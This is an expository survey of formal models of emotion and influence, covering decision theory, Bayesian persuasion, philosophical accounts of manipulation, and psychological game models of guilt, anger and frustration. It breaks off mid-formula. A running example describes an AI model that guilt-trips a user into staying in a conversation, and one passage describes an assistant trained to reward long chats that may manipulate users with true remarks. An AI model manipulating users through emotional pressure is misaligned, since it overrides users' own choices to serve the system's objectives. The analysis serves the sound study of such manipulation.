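# Formal models of emotion as a state that others can influence

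## Influence through feeling when every belief is true

Formal models of emotion in economics, game theory and AI research represent how a person feels at a given moment, her *affective state*, as a variable that affects what she then chooses. Some of these models let a second party change that state. Guilt appeals, provocations and sales pitches timed to a customer's excitement work at least partly in this way, and none of them requires a lie. *Emotional pressure* is influence that changes a person's choice by changing her affective state, without creating a false belief.

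Suppose Dana is chatting with an AI assistant late one evening and wants to go to sleep. While she is calm, leaving is worth 5 to her and staying is worth 3, so she is about to leave. The assistant then truthfully writes that her sister expects her help tonight. Dana feels guilty, and the guilt takes 4 off the value of leaving. Leaving now feels worth only 1, so she stays.

The case has two versions. In the *news* version, Dana did not know that her sister expected help tonight. In the *reminder* version, she knew, and the value of 5 she placed on leaving already took this into account. Standard decision theory easily handles the news version but cannot handle the reminder version without some addition, and many models of emotion are proposals for what to add.

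### The vocabulary of choice

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the usual view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what she chooses, though not everyone accepts this. *Utility* is a number that represents how desirable she finds an option. Subtracting a utility of 4 from a utility of 5 makes sense only if the differences between utilities are meaningful. The standard way to make them meaningful is to offer her lotteries between a better and a worse option, and find the chances at which she is indifferent between the lottery and a third option that she ranks between the two.

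In these models, a *belief* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 in each way the world might be. *Bayesian updating* is the rule for revising beliefs on new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it in two steps: set the confidence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to one.

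A *game* is a situation in which each player's result depends on every player's choices. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by being the only one to change hers. The common tool for modeling a sequence of choices is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the decision-maker is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action.

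People do not always take their best option. AI researchers who try to infer what people want from their behavior often assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so they choose better options more often. With Dana's numbers and no further scaling, she leaves about 88 percent of the time when calm (5 against 3) and about 12 percent of the time when guilty (1 against 3).

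### Why a reminder should do nothing

Suppose that Dana's utilities are fixed and that she updates her beliefs correctly. For each available action, she multiplies its utility in each possible state of the world by her confidence in that state, then adds the results. She chooses the action with the highest total. An outsider can then change her choice only by changing the available actions and their outcomes, or by changing her confidence in the possible states.

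Economists build their models of influence on this division. Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, describes a sender who wants a receiver to do something she would rather not do, and gives the sender two tools. The receiver chooses the action that maximises the expected value of u + t, where u is her own payoff from the action in the true state of the world and t is whatever the sender pays her for it. Paying raises t. Persuading changes which state she thinks she is in. Luo's example is Uber, which can raise a driver's pay for a trip or vary how much the driver sees of the trip before accepting it. Neither tool touches u. (Threats and locked doors are not in Luo's model, but they belong with payment, since they change what an action brings or whether it is available.)

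Information alone can influence decisions to a surprising degree. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2009), a prosecutor faces a judge who wants only to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and who starts out 30 percent confident of guilt. With no evidence she always acquits, and with a perfect investigation she convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor may design the investigation but must report its result honestly. The design that wins him the most convictions returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It therefore returns "guilty" 60 percent of the time, and that result raises the judge's confidence to exactly one half, just enough for her to convict. She knows how he designed the test and updates her beliefs correctly, yet she convicts twice as many people as are guilty. The prosecutor influences her only through her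 beliefs, so if the test gave the same result for every defendant, she would still always acquit.

The news version of Dana's example fits this pattern. Suppose leaving is worth 5 to Dana if her sister expects nothing and 1 if her sister expects help. If p is Dana's confidence that her sister expects help, leaving is worth 5 − 4p, and she prefers to stay once p exceeds one half. The remark raises p from near zero to near one. This gives her a reason to change her mind, and she would probably thank whoever told her.

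In the reminder version, p was already one, so the remark rules out nothing new and Dana's beliefs stay the same. Her utilities are fixed, and nobody has added or removed an option, or paid or threatened her (unless one counts the guilt itself as a penalty for leaving). Leaving therefore still totals 5, and she should go to bed. Adding noise to her choices does not give the reminder any effect, since a Boltzmann-rational Dana leaves 88 percent of the time both before and after it. Anyone who fitted that model to her and then saw her stay would have to conclude either that she had made one of her occasional mistakes or that she had wanted to stay all along.

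The argument holds only for a pure reminder, which is rarer than it looks. Dana might infer from the assistant's raising the matter that it is more urgent than she thought, and then she has learned something. She might also have known about her sister but not had it in mind. In *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) concede that even the uninformative parts of a message may affect beliefs through framing, salience and attention, which blurs the line between messages that work by changing beliefs and messages that do not. They describe a case documented by Huberman and Regev (2001). In November 1997, *Nature* and an inside page of the *New York Times* reported that a drug from the company EntreMed might cure a type of cancer, and the shares rose 28 percent. Five months later, the *Times* printed an almost identical article on its front page. The shares returned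 330 percent in a day and did not fall back to their old level over the following year. The case shows that old facts can move people who had every chance to know them. But the front page may have reached investors who had missed the story the first time, so the case is better evidence about attention than about excitement.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow nevertheless distinguish between two kinds of model. In *belief-based* models, a message works by changing what the receiver thinks is true, whether or not she reasons well. In *preference-based* models, it works independently of her beliefs, for instance because advertising enters the utility function directly. They draw the distinction because it affects whether persuasion can harm the receiver. In a simple belief-based model, the existence of persuasion cannot leave a rational receiver worse off in expectation, because she can always ignore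 what does not help her, but this guarantee no longer holds when a message works through emotion.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers discuss guilt appeals in debates about manipulation, and they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) starts from ten tactics, including guilt, that someone might use on another person after failing to give them good reasons. Most accounts of what these tactics have in common treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a form of trickery, or as a form of pressure.

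If manipulation must bypass reason in the strict sense, producing behaviour with no input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising to do, then none of Irving's tactics qualifies. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation must be hidden, which would also exclude guilt trips, because the target will almost certainly notice them. If "bypass" covers any non-rational influence, then graphic warnings about smoking can count as manipulation. Many people think these warnings perfectly acceptable, yet they work in the same way as Dana's reminder, by giving no new information but provoking a strong feeling that leads to a different choice.

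Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that defining manipulation as bypassing reason includes cases that aren't manipulation and leaves out cases that are. People take testimony from trusted sources at face value, and use rules of thumb such as preferring what they recognise, without deliberating and without being manipulated. Peer pressure and charm, however, are manipulative but need not bypass reason. The first objection depends on Klenk's equating rationality with conscious deliberation, so someone who thinks that trusting a reliable source is itself rational can reject it. The second is harder to answer, because a teenager who gives in to peer pressure and smokes to keep her friends may have thought carefully about the decision.

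Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception from beliefs to other states of mind. Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it does not suit the situation. A guilt trip, on this view, tricks its target into guilt that is misplaced or too strong. This reasonably explains what is wrong with the reminder, since Dana had already counted her sister once in arriving at 5, and the further 4 comes from counting her again. In the news version some guilt is fitting, so the complaint would have to be that 4 is too much. That requires a standard for how guilty a person ought to feel, which the models of choice do not include. Trickery also does not explain nagging or charm well, because it is hard to point to any faulty state of mind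 in those cases.

On the pressure account, the manipulator makes refusing unpleasant, but not so unpleasant that it amounts to coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King gave the example in 1986 of a patient who takes a drug, unconvinced, because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Such pressure needs no false belief, so the account can cover true remarks. It fits Dana less well, because the assistant does not sulk or withdraw anything if she leaves. The unpleasantness comes from her own conscience, and the remark only triggers it. Most writers on pressure in any case hold only that it is one way to manipulate among others. In 2025, Noggle proposed that trickery and pressure both induce mistakes, and that the mistake under pressure is akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement. That describes Dana well if she stays while still thinking that she ought to go to bed. Whether pressure always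 works through akrasia is in dispute.

The first attempt to apply these ideas to language models, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2021), joined them with "or". It calls a system's communication manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because her deliberation was bypassed, she adopted a faulty mental state, or she faces a penalty from the system for not complying. Guilt-tripping is one of its examples. The definition does not require intent. The paper proposes inferring what benefits a system from its training objective, so an assistant whose training rewarded long conversations would benefit from Dana's staying. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) replies that the objective is not enough, since a model can also learn manipulative behavior by imitating text that people write online.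 Kenton and colleagues conceded that their definition might be too broad, since it includes moving stories and jokes that initially mislead the listener, but for safety they preferred to know about all such cases.

Klenk thinks this breadth defeats the purpose, because a designer would not know which kind of influence to design against. Klenk's own criterion depends on why a person or an optimising process selected the influence. The influence is manipulative if the aim was to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain the choice of means. "You promised to give it to me!" may therefore be a guilt trip or an ordinary complaint, and no classifier could distinguish the two from the words alone. News and reminders can each be manipulative or not under this criterion. If an assistant told Dana something true and new only because guilt keeps users online, it would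 manipulate her by Klenk's criterion, even though she had gained a good reason to stay.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), an experimental study from Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants, returns to the first idea by defining manipulation as influence on a person's decisions that deliberately circumvents or degrades her capacity to reason. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is one special case of manipulation, and coercion is separate. This definition allows for manipulation by true statements. The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues in the model's messages. Some of these (false promises, false urgency) need a falsehood, while appeals to guilt and to fear do not. The definition is still open to Klenk's objection, because pressure to conform is also among the eight cues, and a person can give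 in to it with her capacity to reason intact.

### Two routes from a remark to a changed choice

Formal models of emotion explain in one of two ways why the remark leads Dana to stay. Some start from a true belief. Dana learns that her sister expects help, the belief makes her feel guilty, and the guilt lowers the value of leaving. In the ordinary treatment of news, the loss of 4 from leaving depends on the fact. If her sister in truth expected nothing, Dana would lose nothing by leaving, whatever she believed. If the loss comes from guilt, it depends on the belief, and she would lose 4 even if the belief were mistaken. Her utility then depends partly on her beliefs, and game theorists call a game with such players a *psychological game*. This does not yet explain the reminder's effect, because Dana held the belief beforehand and presumably already felt whatever guilt came with it.

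In other models, a cue changes the feeling directly. The remark makes Dana feel guilty without changing any of her beliefs. Klenk repeats a similar example from Anne Barnhill, in which an estate agent's freshly baked cookies can warm buyers to a house even though they know why the agent baked them. Leaving is worth 5 to Dana in one affective state and 1 in another, and the remark moves her from the first to the second, so in these models it does make her stay. But the same option now has two values under the same facts, and someone has to decide which one an assistant acting for Dana should use.

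## Psychological games and guilt about what others expect

In ordinary game theory, a player's utility depends only on how play ends. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which utility can also depend on beliefs. The same ending can be worth 5 to a player under some beliefs and 1 under others.

A *first-order* belief is about what other people will do, a *second-order* belief is about their first-order beliefs, and so on without end. Guilt over disappointing someone involves second-order beliefs, because Dana can feel she is letting her sister down only if she has some idea of what her sister expects her to do.

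Economists had studied games with uncertain players long before 1989. In an auction for a painting, for instance, a bidder may not know how much the others value it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, explain how psychological games differ. The bidder is uncertain about tastes, which the modeler fixes in advance, whereas the beliefs that affect utility in a psychological game are about the players' own choices, which the modeler is trying to predict. The modeler therefore has to work out the utilities and the choices together.

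### Equilibrium when utility depends on beliefs

In the *bravery game*, one of the 1989 examples, only one player makes a decision. Bob can act boldly or timidly while his friends look on. He prefers to be timid unless his friends expect him to be bold, in which case he would rather not disappoint them. Let q be the probability that Bob thinks his friends assign to his being bold. Acting boldly is worth 2 − q to him and acting timidly 3(1 − q), so he prefers to be bold when q exceeds one half.

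A *psychological Nash equilibrium* consists of a strategy for each player and a set of beliefs that meet two conditions. First, every belief is correct, so each player expects the others to follow the strategies they do follow, knows what they expect of her, and so on up the sequence. Second, no player would gain if she alone changed her strategy while all the beliefs stayed the same. Bob's friends influence him because the second condition holds their beliefs fixed. When he considers backing out, they still expect him to be bold, so he takes their disappointment into account.

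The bravery game has three equilibria. In the first, Bob's friends are sure that he will be bold, and he is. In the second, they are sure that he will be timid, and he is. In the third, they put the chance that he will be bold at one half, and he is indifferent between the two. If his utilities did not depend on beliefs, he would take his best option whatever his friends expected. Instead, he gets 1 in the bold equilibrium and 3 in the timid one. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2016) follows the 1989 paper in setting the friends' utilities at 4 in the bold equilibrium and 1 in the timid one. The friends therefore do better in the equilibrium where they expect him to be bold, and Bob does worse, although nobody has paid, threatened or misled him.

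In Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti's 1989 framework, the only beliefs that could affect a player's utility were her own beliefs before play began. Battigalli and Dufwenberg allowed utility to depend also on beliefs that she revises during play, on the other players' beliefs, and on their plans. For example, Bob does not let Ann down by taking her money if she planned to throw it away. The revised beliefs matter most for Dana, because in the 1989 framework news that reached her halfway through the evening could not change her utilities unless the modeler started a new game after it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also showed how to analyze players who reason about one another without having reached an equilibrium.

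### A formula for guilt

The simplest model of guilt in this framework comes from Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*. One player lets another down if, because of the first player's choice, the second gets less than she expected to get before play began. A player who dislikes letting others down tries to maximize the expected value of

own payoff − θ × max(0, what the other expected − what the other got).

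Payoffs here are material results, usually money. The number θ ≥ 0 is the player's *guilt sensitivity*, which the modeler fixes in advance. The "max" means the player feels no guilt if the other person gets at least what she expected.

*Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020), a survey of the field, illustrates the formula with a traveler who takes a taxi in a foreign country and will never see the driver again. Suppose she has $20, thinks the driver expects a $5 tip, and has a θ of 2. If she tips $5, her utility is 15. If she tips $3, she keeps $17 but lets him down by $2, so her utility is 17 − 4 = 13. Tipping nothing gives her 20 − 10 = 10, and tipping $6 gives her 14. Each dollar she holds back from the expected tip adds 1 to her utility, but guilt subtracts θ, so she tips exactly what she thinks he expects if θ is above 1 and nothing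 if θ is below 1. The driver has no move in this game, but if a guidebook convinced her that drivers expect $8, she would tip $3 more.

The formula does not depend on whether the person let down knows whom to blame. In a second version, *guilt from blame*, a player dislikes it when others think he meant to let them down. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show the difference with an example of theft. Ann and Bob can each steal Cleo's $2, and if both steal they get $1 each. Suppose both have a θ between 1 and 2, and everyone expects them not to steal. With simple guilt, a lone thief gains $2 but suffers guilt of 2θ, which is more than 2, so neither steals. With guilt from blame, Cleo sees only that her money is gone. She would put no more than half of the blame on at least one of them, and that person would steal, because his or her guilt would be at most θ, which is less than the $2 gain. In Dana's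 case, guilt from blame would depend on whether her sister was likely to find out that Dana had known she was waiting.

### Trust reveals an expectation

The traveler had to guess what the driver expected, but people also reveal their expectations through their actions. In a trust game from the Battigalli and Dufwenberg survey, Ann can play safe and get 5, or trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives them 10 each, or grab 14 and leave her with nothing. Grabbing is worth 14 − θτ to Bob, where τ is the payoff Ann expected when she chose, so he shares if θτ is greater than 4. However sensitive he is, he will grab if he thinks Ann expected almost nothing.

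But Bob has seen Ann trust him. Had she expected less than 5 from trusting, she would have played safe. If he takes her to be rational, he concludes that τ is at least 5 and that guilt would reduce his payoff from grabbing by at least 5θ. If his sensitivity θ is above 4/5, this reduction is more than 4, so grabbing gives him less than 10 and he shares. Ann can reason the same way, so she trusts him and expects 10, which makes grabbing even less attractive. Dufwenberg named this argument *psychological forward induction*.

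In a version with smaller stakes, Battigalli and Dufwenberg found three equilibria, so equilibrium alone does not predict whether Ann will trust Bob. In one, she trusts him and he shares. In another, she is sure he would grab, so she plays safe, and he would feel no guilt about grabbing because he knows she expects it. In the third, she puts the chance of his sharing at 2/5, which is too low for her to trust him. Only the first equilibrium is consistent with forward induction.

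In the same paper, Bob needs less sensitivity to guilt if Ann can choose among several investments, with the larger ones leaving him more to divide. With one investment θ must exceed 2, but with many it need only be slightly above 1. Even if Bob shares, the smallest investment pays Ann barely more than playing safe, so she would choose it only if she were nearly certain that he will share, and then moderate guilt is enough to make him do so. Since Ann can count on that payoff, choosing the next larger investment shows that she expects even more, and the same reasoning applies to each larger investment in turn.

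### Stated expectations and promises

Ann can also tell Bob what she expects. In a footnote to their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg suggest that someone who fears being hurt by a guilt-prone person might announce high expectations or say that the loss would be large.

Suppose that Bob's sensitivity is one half, so that he shares only if he thinks Ann expected more than 8. After she trusts him, he thinks it equally likely that she expected 5 or 9. The average is 7, so grabbing is worth 14 − 3.5 = 10.5 to him, and he grabs. If Ann in fact expects 9 and tells him so, and he believes her, grabbing is worth only 9.5 to him. He then shares, and she gets 10 instead of nothing, although the money that each choice pays has not changed.

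Whether Ann harmed Bob by telling him what she expected depends on how the model defines his guilt. It may depend on what he believes she expected or on what she in fact expected, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that the two versions predict the same behavior. Bob now gets 10. In the first version, he would have enjoyed 10.5 if Ann had kept quiet, so she left him worse off. In the second, he would have grabbed and ended up, without knowing it, with 9.5, so she left him better off. Even in the first version he had no reason to avoid hearing her, since she might have said 5, and he could then have grabbed for 11.5. The guarantee that information does not hurt a rational receiver on average therefore holds in this example. In their 2007 paper, Battigalli and Dufwenberg leave open whether Bob was harmed, saying that their formula represents what a player tries to maximize, not a utility that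 he experiences.

Bob also needs a reason to believe Ann's announcement, because she would gain by saying 9 even if she expected only 5. In equilibrium, he would learn nothing from it, because he would already know what she expected. Stating an expectation can have an effect only while beliefs are unsettled, or when a game has several equilibria and the statement helps the players settle on one.

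A high expectation can also backfire. If Bob cares more about reciprocity, the wish to return kindness for kindness, than about guilt, then the more Ann expected to gain by trusting him, the less kind her trust was to him and the less he wants to share. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out in their survey that a high expectation therefore makes a guilt-prone Bob more likely to share and a reciprocating Bob less likely to.

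A promise also raises expectations, but it is made by the person who would feel the guilt. Suppose that Bob, still with a sensitivity of one half, promises to share. If Ann believes him, she expects 10. If he knows that she believes him, grabbing is worth 14 − 5 = 9 to him, so he keeps his word, and Ann was right to believe it. Charness and Dufwenberg proposed in 2006 that this kind of self-fulfilling belief helps explain why communication can foster trust. Under the same formula, the promise fails if Ann does not believe Bob and he knows it, because she then expects nothing and he feels no guilt about grabbing.

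A promise binds Bob only by changing what Ann expects, because the formula has no separate term for the wrong of breaking a promise. Anyone who wanted to commit him to sharing could get him to promise it to a person who would believe him.

### Limits of the guilt model

The formula allows any expectation to cause guilt, however unreasonable. Battigalli and Dufwenberg assume this for simplicity and accept that it may be unrealistic. If the taxi driver expected the traveler to hand over everything in her wallet, she might find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. So raising expectations must stop increasing guilt at some point, but the formula doesn't determine where.

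Guilt of this kind also gives players no reason to exceed low expectations. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that in games without chance where everyone moves once, at the same time, every equilibrium in unrandomized strategies among selfish players is also an equilibrium among guilt-prone players. Players who expect selfish behavior are not let down by it, so they give others no cause for guilt.

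Avoiding guilt can even leave the other person worse off. In another of their examples, Ann chooses for Bob between a sure $5 and an even chance of $0 or $12. Suppose he expects her to take the gamble, which is worth $6 on average. With the gamble, he gets $6 less than he expected half of the time, an average shortfall of $3. With the sure payment, the shortfall is only $1. Ann therefore takes the sure payment, although it gives him less on average, because the formula includes his disappointments but not his windfalls.

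The assumption that players' beliefs are correct is harder to defend in psychological games than in ordinary ones. Battigalli and Dufwenberg see little reason to think that people reach an equilibrium more easily in games that are more complicated and may have more equilibria. Their 2007 model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's sensitivity, which they call "clearly farfetched", though a modeler can relax this assumption by drawing the sensitivities at random. Most later work has been experimental. Modeling anger and anxiety requires different formulas.

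### Why the formula fits the news and misses the reminder

Suppose that help tonight is worth 4 to Dana's sister, that Dana would give it if she stayed up, and that Dana's sensitivity is 1. In the news version, Dana first believes that her sister expects nothing, so leaving is worth 5. Then she learns that her sister expects the full 4. Going to bed would now leave her sister 4 short of what she expects, so leaving is worth 5 − 4 = 1. Staying is worth 3, so Dana stays. The guilt comes entirely from the expectation, so if her sister needed help just as badly but no longer expected any from Dana, the formula would assign no guilt to leaving.

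In the reminder version, the value of 5 already includes Dana's guilt, so leaving must be worth 9 to her before guilt is subtracted (9 − 4 = 5). After the remark, her own payoff is still 9, her sister still expects 4 and her sensitivity is still 1, so leaving is still worth 5 and she should go to bed. The extension to revised beliefs does not help, because the remark gives her nothing to revise. Leaving would be worth 1 if her sister expected 8, which would be news to Dana, or if Dana's sensitivity doubled (9 − 2 × 4 = 1), but sensitivity is a fixed trait in the model.

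The formula also attaches guilt only to how the game ends, so a person who foresees the guilt can avoid it. If Bob shares so that he won't feel guilty, he never feels guilty, even though guilt determined the outcome. Battigalli and Dufwenberg remark that economists are naturally interested in this counterfactual guilt, while psychologists tend to study guilt that people actually feel. Dana feels guilty during the conversation, before she has let anyone down, and the formula has no term for that feeling.

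A modeler could match Dana's choices by letting θ rise whenever someone mentions her sister. Her utility would then depend on her state at the time as well as on her beliefs, and psychological game theory doesn't specify what raises θ or how long it stays high. If the modeler instead keeps θ fixed, an observer who trusts the formula and sees Dana stay after the reminder would infer a sensitivity of at least 1.5, the level at which 9 − 4θ falls to 3. The observer would then overestimate how much guilt affects her on an evening when nobody mentions her sister.

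### Making the games computable

The framework is hard to use even where it fits. In *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*, Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019) say that it is abstract, involves infinite hierarchies of beliefs, and gives little guidance on how to model a particular motivation. Computer scientists and logicians have tried to replace the hierarchies with something smaller.

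Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Language-based Games*, define utility over descriptions in a formal language that the modeler picks. Each description, called a *situation*, is a largest possible set of statements in that language that can all be true together. A player can prefer one situation to another only if the language can express the difference between them. In one example, a man wants his marriage proposal to be a surprise. He gets a utility of 1 if he proposes when his girlfriend does not expect it, or holds back when she does, and 0 otherwise. The language needs only the statements "he proposes" and "she believes that he will propose", and the utilities involve no probabilities. For Dana, "my sister believes that I will help" might be enough.

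Such coarse beliefs can leave a game with no equilibrium. If the man is certain to propose, his girlfriend expects it and he would rather wait. If there is any chance that he will not, she does not fully believe that he will, so he strictly prefers to propose. With a continuous scale of surprise, he could toss a coin, she would put the chance at one half, and he would be indifferent between proposing and waiting. Battigalli and Dufwenberg had proved that an equilibrium always exists if utility varies continuously with beliefs, but a yes-or-no belief breaks that condition. Bjorndahl and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, players still have some strategies they could justify by reasoning about one another.

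A language could also include the statement "someone has just reminded Dana", and her utility could depend on it. This would represent the reminder, but only because the modeler had written its effect in by hand.

In their later work on intentions, Bjorndahl and colleagues start from *Bayesian games*, the standard tool for games with private information. Each player has a *type*, which encodes what she knows and what she believes about the other players' types. Types can already capture some feelings about other people's beliefs. In one example, a student who has no idea of the answer to a yes-or-no question can guess or pass in front of a classmate. Passing has a utility of −2 and a correct guess has a utility of 5. A wrong guess has a utility of −5 if the classmate does not know the answer and −15 if she does. Guessing therefore has an average utility of 0 in the first case and −5 in the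 second, so the student guesses only if the classmate does not know the answer.

This works because the classmate's belief is about a fact. Guilt and surprise involve beliefs about what a player will do, and an ordinary Bayesian game cannot represent these because the states that players have beliefs about do not include their strategies. Bjorndahl and colleagues therefore give each player two strategies, an intended one and an actual one. A player's type fixes her intended strategy, so others can have beliefs about it, but she remains free to choose her actual strategy. The two must coincide in equilibrium, and the test for an equilibrium is whether she would gain by departing from what she intended and others expected. Every psychological game has a counterpart of this kind with the same preferences. The equilibria that Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti defined correspond to a special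 class of the counterpart's equilibria, and a few types can be enough to find them.

*Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for equilibria. It extends PRISM-games, a program that verifies properties of systems with several decision-makers, and uses the requirement that beliefs be correct in equilibrium. If a player shares with probability p, the others believe that the probability is p, she believes that they believe it, and so on, so a single number replaces the whole hierarchy of beliefs. The program solves an optimization problem for each way of choosing which actions each player uses with positive probability. The number of such choices grows very quickly with the number of actions, and is over a million for two players with ten actions each.

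One of their test cases is a pedestrian who may cross in front of a car that has the right of way. Her fear of a fine lowers her utility in proportion to the probability that she crosses, and a weight sets how strongly. With a weight of 2, there is an equilibrium in which she crosses half of the time and the car slows down three-quarters of the time, which could be dangerous. With a weight of 5, the only equilibrium is that she waits and the car keeps its speed. When the researchers repeated a version of this encounter ten times and let the players keep an imperfect record of past behavior, the game had 506 states and took about a minute to solve.

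To solve games with several stages, Kwiatkowska and colleagues let a player's utility at each stage depend only on beliefs about the actions taken at that stage. This rules out Bob's inference from Ann's trust that she expected at least 5, and they leave such revisions of belief to future work. The program could compare an equilibrium in which the sister expects help with one in which she does not, but it could not model the change in Dana's belief when the assistant tells her the news.

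## Anger, anxiety and suspense produced by another player's moves

A player in the guilt model looks ahead to how the game will end, while an angry player compares what he can still get with what he expected before someone else moved. A model of anger therefore has to follow his beliefs as they change during play. *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith, 2019) builds such a model on two ideas from psychology. People become frustrated when they unexpectedly fail to get something they care about, and frustrated people become aggressive.

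### From frustration to the wish to hurt

A player's frustration at a given point in the game is

max(0, the payoff he first expected − the best payoff he can still expect).

"First" means before anyone has moved, so nobody is frustrated at the start, and a player who expected little cannot become very frustrated later.

The formula uses the best payoff a player can still expect, rather than the payoff he currently expects, because the latter depends partly on his own plans. Suppose Ann can end a game with 1 for each player, or let Bob choose between 2 for each and 0 for each. Bob expects her to end it, but plans to choose 0 for each if she doesn't. If she lets him choose, his expected payoff falls from 1 to 0. Under a formula based on current expectations, he would be angry at Ann, perhaps enough to carry out his senseless plan. Under the actual formula, he is not frustrated, because he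 can still get 2.

A frustrated player chooses the action that maximizes

own payoff − θ × (his blame of each other player × that player's payoff, added up).

Here θ is the player's sensitivity to anger. His blame of any one person never exceeds his frustration, so a player who is not frustrated cares only about his own payoff. The more he blames someone, the more of his own payoff he will give up to lower that person's.

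In the main example, Ann can make a fair offer, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or a greedy one. Bob can accept the greedy offer, which gives her 3 and him 1, or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. If he was sure she would be fair, he expected 2 but can get at most 1 after a greedy offer, so his frustration is 2 − 1 = 1. If he blames Ann for all of it, accepting is worth 1 − 3θ to him and rejecting is worth 0, so he rejects if θ is above 1/3. If he was sure she would be greedy, he is not frustrated and accepts, however large θ is.

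Now suppose that Bob thought the two offers equally likely and planned to accept either. He expected 1.5, so a greedy offer leaves him with a frustration of 0.5, which makes him angry enough to reject it only if θ is above 2/3. If he had instead planned to reject a greedy offer, he would have expected only 1, so the offer would not frustrate him and he would accept it. When θ is above 2/3, Bob therefore cannot carry out either plan. The model deals with such cases by letting players be uncertain about their own reactions.

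The formula predicts the same frustration from missing a small chance of a large prize as from missing a large chance of a small prize, if the expected values are equal. For example, someone who misses a one-in-a-million chance of winning a million dollars is as frustrated as someone who loses a dollar she was sure of. Battigalli and colleagues point out this implication but take no position on whether it is realistic.

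### Whom the frustrated player blames

The model has three versions, which differ in how a frustrated player assigns blame. Under *simple anger*, he blames everyone else in the game for all of his frustration, including people who did nothing. Suppose the example also includes a bystander called Darryl, and Bob has a second way to accept the greedy offer, which reduces Darryl's payoff by 4 and changes nothing else. Bob prefers this to any other reply, because he still gets 1 while the others' combined payoff falls from 3 to −1. A more familiar case is a handyman who hits his thumb with a hammer and lashes out at his apprentice.

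Under *anger from blaming behavior*, Bob blames each person according to how much better he could have done had that person acted differently. He could have had 1 more if Ann had made a different offer, so he still blames her for all of his frustration, but he does not blame Darryl, who made no choice. This rule can fail to assign blame when several people cause the same harm. If a crowd throws buckets of water at someone leaving a building, the victim blames no one, because she would have been soaked even if any one of them had not thrown.

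Under *anger from blaming intentions*, Bob compares what Ann planned to give him with the most she could have planned to give him. If he thinks she meant to be fair and made the greedy offer by mistake, he does not blame her and accepts the offer. If he thinks she planned to make the greedy offer with a 50% chance and expected him to accept it, he blames her for half of his frustration.

The evidence on displaced anger is mixed. Card and Dahl (2011) showed that police get more reports of husbands assaulting their wives when a local football team loses a game it was favored to win, which fits simple anger. But when Persson (2018) had people play the hammer game in a laboratory, they were about as frustrated as the model predicts and punished nobody.

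### When provoking someone pays

If Ann and Bob are the only players, Ann never gains from making Bob angry. Anger changes his choice only by making him willing to give up money to lower her payoff, so she cannot end up with more than if he had stayed calm. If she expects him to reject the greedy offer, she makes the fair one, and he gets 2 instead of 1. Battigalli and colleagues prove that in games where one player leads and one follows, and no two outcomes tie, an anger-prone follower does at least as well in equilibrium as a selfish one. The proof assumes that the leader knows how anger-prone the follower is. Bob's temper does not deter Ann if he blames intentions, because in an equilibrium where she makes the fair offer, he would treat a greedy one as a slip.

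An outsider can profit, however, by raising Bob's expectations with a true statement. Suppose that Bob's θ is 1/2 and that he thinks the two offers equally likely. If Ann makes the greedy offer, accepting is worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to him, so he accepts. Now suppose that a rival who wants the deal to fail has truthfully told him that Ann nearly always makes the fair offer. If she makes the greedy offer this time, his frustration is close to 1 and accepting is worth about −0.5, so he rejects it.

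Ann can also profit if Bob has someone else to punish. When Darryl is in the game and Bob feels simple anger, Bob accepts the greedy offer however angry he is, so Ann gets her 3. If Ann received 1 of the 4 that Darryl loses, Bob would still hurt Darryl, because the combined payoff of the other two would fall from 3 to 0. Ann would then get 4, more than a calm Bob would have given her.

An experiment by Gneezy and Imas suggests that provocation may also benefit the provoker because anger impairs thinking. The model cannot represent this without a theory of how emotions change a player's mental abilities.

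Other players may simply want to frustrate their opponents. Hu, Sanjab and Saad (2018), in *Dynamic Psychological Game Theory for Secure Internet of Battlefield Things (IoBT) Systems*, model a soldier who crosses a battlefield and needs to connect to some of the networked devices along the way, while an attacker with limited power tries to jam the connections. Each of them maximizes

own payoff + ω × max(0, what the opponent expected − what the opponent got),

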